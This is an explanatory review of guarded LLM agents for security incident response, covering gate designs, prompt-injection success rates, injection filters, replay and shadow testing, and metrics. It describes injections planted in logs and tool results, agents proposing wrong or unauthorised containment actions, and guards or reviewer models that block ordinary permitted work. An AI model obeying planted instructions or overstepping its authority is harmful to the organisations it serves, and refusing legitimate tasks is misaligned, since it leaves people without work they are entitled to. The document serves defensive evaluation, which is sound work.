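*Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response*, a paper for a workshop at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, describes GIRA, a system that puts five gates between a model's proposal and its execution.

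| Gate | What it does |
|---|---|
| Policy | Applies written rules about what the agent may do |
| Schema | Checks the format and limits of every parameter |
| Risk | Compares the action's risk score with a ceiling |
| Injection detection | Looks for planted instructions in the material the agent reads |
| Escalation | Sends the remaining high-risk actions to a person |

A gate can also turn a proposed action into a dry run.

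The paper proposes a set of measures called the Operational Evaluation Protocol. These include how long the system takes to detect and mitigate an incident, the blast radius of its actions, how often planted instructions succeed, and how often the agent takes unauthorised actions.

The evaluation used 2,250 simulated runs, covering nine versions of the system, five incidents and four kinds of injection. With all the gates instead of none, the injection success rate fell from 0.640 to 0 and the blast-radius score fell from 0.736 to 0.145, but mitigation took 4.7 steps instead of 2.4.

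Policy and schema checks alone reduced the injection success rate to 0.040. Most of that reduction probably came from the policy rules, because a schema without them barely helped in Agent-Lock's test. The attacks that still succeeded were planted in tool call results, so the paper recommends a separate check for injections.

The full system still had a blast radius of 0.145 even though no injection succeeded, so some disruption came from actions that the gates allowed for other reasons. A SOC that tracked only injections would miss that disruption.

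These runs used a scripted planner instead of a language model. The script behaves predictably from one run to the next, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the gates. But the runs do not show how often a real model would propose a harmful action, or what it would do after a refusal.

Results are worse in tests with real models. *LEANGUARD*, which checks each tool call against formally defined rules, reduced the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of injections hidden in material the agent read from 22.3% to 3.8%. The test did not involve security incidents, but it shows why a result of zero in a scripted simulation is not a reliable forecast.

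### Real models behind the checks

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* includes a live test of a system with a closed action list and a program that checks parameters. The researchers simulated three attacks against a test computer and recorded the actions that a small open-weight model proposed. Every action required manual approval, and none were carried out.

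| Simulated attack | Alerts | What the model proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords for remote login | 26 | 36 blocks of the attacker's address |
| Opening a reverse shell | 14 | 1 order to end a process, with the wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 blocks of the attacker's address |

All 36 proposals in the password attack had the right action and target. The parameter check would have rejected the wrong process. In the third attack, the model never proposed disabling the misused account, so the attacker could have logged in again from another address.

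The researchers count the third attack as a success for the closed list because blocking an address is an approved action, but being on the list did not make it the right response. The checks limited the harm the model could do but did not make it any better at containing two of the three attacks.

They also tested a filter that looks for prompt injections before the model reads a log. It detected 94.5% of 200 attacks, compared with 25.0% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. However, it raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Most of the attacks came from general collections of harmful requests, so the filter might do worse against false explanations that resemble ordinary log text.

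*Agentra* (Patel, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger system on 120 events, 58 of them malicious. One model writes a response plan and another reviews it. Other parts of the system screen outside information, check actions against a catalogue and request approval. The study compared the full system with fixed playbooks and with a planning model that lacked these supporting parts.

| System | Attacks with at least one suitable response | False alarms that received a response | Plans with a harmful action |
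|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed playbooks | 55% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as planner only | 90% | 97% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the full system | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 as planner only | 91% | 80% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 in the full system | 57% | 27% | 0% |

The full system removed the harmful actions but still responded to many false alarms. This is possible because Patel and colleagues count an action as harmful only if it is irreversible and taken while the attacker is still exploring the network. Isolating a healthy payroll server would not count, because someone could reconnect it. However, some responses to false alarms may have involved only extra monitoring.

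Adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review GPT-5's plans, without the later components, reduced the share of attacks that received a suitable response from 91% to 14%. The reviewer rejected most of the plans, and many cases ran out of time. Patel and colleagues ran each version only once and simulated the human approval, so small differences between versions mean little.

*AgentSOC* provides almost no evidence about its safety checks, because its researchers tested one incident on a simulated network of 50 nodes and carried out no real actions. The analysis took 506 milliseconds, of which the language model used 480. The system ranks responses by this score:

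0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact.

Isolating the workstation scored 0.599, compared with 0.105 for monitoring it. The formula has no term for the chance that the alert is false, so isolation could rank first even on weak evidence. In the example, the system had also discarded a harmless explanation because it found no scheduled task or service linked to the user. That link could equally have been missing because the records were incomplete.

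### Replaying incidents and running in shadow

A SOC can begin with a model that has read-only access. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built during 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC. Its tools could search logs and look up devices but could not change anything, so a failed run wasted an investigation without causing an outage. Analysts reused the assistant's output in more than 90% of the cases where they used it. This shows they found it useful, but not that the output was correct, since analysts can copy mistakes.

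The firm can next replay past incidents. The model should receive only what analysts knew at each moment, because later notes would reveal the answer. The policy engine also needs the inventory, staff roster and approvals as they stood at the time. The replayed incidents should include many false alarms, incidents where waiting was correct, and incidents with text planted in the logs. A second analyst should review the original decisions, since the first may have isolated the wrong machine.

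When the model proposes something the analysts didn't do, such as isolating WS-114 ten minutes earlier, a replay of the old logs cannot show how the attacker would have reacted.

In a shadow run, the system receives live alerts and proposes actions, and the policy engine rules on them, but none are carried out. Analysts handle the incidents without seeing the proposals, and someone later compares the proposals with what the analysts did. This tests the system on current data, with problems such as missing inventory records and late alerts.

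The shadow system must also send the model any refusals. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows mathematically that recordings of an unguarded agent may not predict how it behaves once a gate starts blocking its actions, because a refusal changes what the agent does next and the recordings contain no refusals. Ray therefore also reran complete tasks with and without the gate.

To test the complete system, a SOC needs a small test network with spare workstations and a copy of a domain controller. There the program can really isolate a machine, the simulated attacker can move elsewhere, and the model can respond to a refusal. The testers should know the firm's rules and try to get around them. If they use only a fixed list of old prompt injections, the firm will learn little about an attacker who adapts.

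### What to measure

A guard can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything, including ordinary tasks. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 23 to 13 of 32. With another guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 ordinary tasks.

The number of blocked calls is also a poor measure of lost work, because an agent may recover from a block. *TACT-Bench* (2026) counts a block as false only when a guard stops an authorised action in a harmless case and never approves it later. One guard it tested blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, but 91.7% of the affected conversations still ended safely, and none of the blocks counted as false. In another comparison, a guard interrupted 4.8% of harmless conversations, and the task failed in all of them.

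Suppose the invented firm replays 500 alerts, of which 100 required containment. The model proposes 110 containment actions, 90 correct and 20 wrong. The checks, including human approvals, allow 84 of the correct actions and 4 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | How the firm counts it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Wrong actions allowed, as a share of all actions allowed | 4 of 88, or 4.5% |
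| Blocked good actions | Correct proposals refused and never approved later | 6 of 90, or 6.7% |
| Attacks left uncontained | Alerts that needed containment but did not get it | 16 of 100 |
| Unauthorised proposals | Proposals beyond the authority of the user or agent, and how many the checks allowed | 7 of 110, none allowed |
| Delay | Time from the alert to the final decision | Median 12 seconds, but over 9 minutes for the slowest 5% |

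The model proposed nothing suitable for 10 of the 16 uncontained attacks, and the checks blocked the right action in the other 6. Loosening the policy would therefore help in fewer than half of these cases. The median does not reflect the slowest cases, which probably waited for human approval.

The firm should also report wrong actions by tier. It could tell whether the model was investigating or guessing by measuring how often the model fetched evidence about a target before acting on it, as Barnes did in OpenSec.

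For each failure, the log should record which check stopped the proposal. Barbieri and colleagues use separate labels for a badly formatted report, an unsupported action, a target missing from the evidence and an investigation that ran out of time or queries. An engineer can fix a formatting error by changing the prompt or the parser, whereas a target missing from the evidence may mean that the model invented a machine.

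### How little 50 clean runs prove

Suppose the firm tests its system 50 times and sees no harmful action. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058.

The test therefore does not rule out a failure rate of almost 6%. If the model made 1,000 similar proposals a month, about 58 could be harmful.

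| Independent runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Repeating the same case adds less information than testing a new one. Agent-Lock's zero violations on adversarial cases came from 75 runs but only 15 different cases. If the repeats added no information, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 18%. GIRA's 2,250 runs likewise covered only five incidents.

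Few SOCs have 3,000 suitable past incidents, so some testing has to continue after the system goes live. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure cloud service did this with agents that repair network faults. The agents first suggest repairs, then carry them out with approval, and later act alone on approved types of fault. Before moving to the next stage, an agent has to spend a minimum period meeting targets for correct repairs, speed, unnecessary actions, reversals and human overrides.

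Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults by themselves and made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases. The paper gives no case counts, and network faults, unlike security incidents, involve no attacker trying to deceive the agent.

If an Azure agent's failures on one type of fault exceed a limit, the system automatically moves it down a level of autonomy for that type only. In the invented firm, two mistaken workstation isolations in a quarter already trigger a review, and the software could require approval for every isolation until the review is finished. A new model version should also go through the replay and shadow tests, because the earlier results came from a different model.
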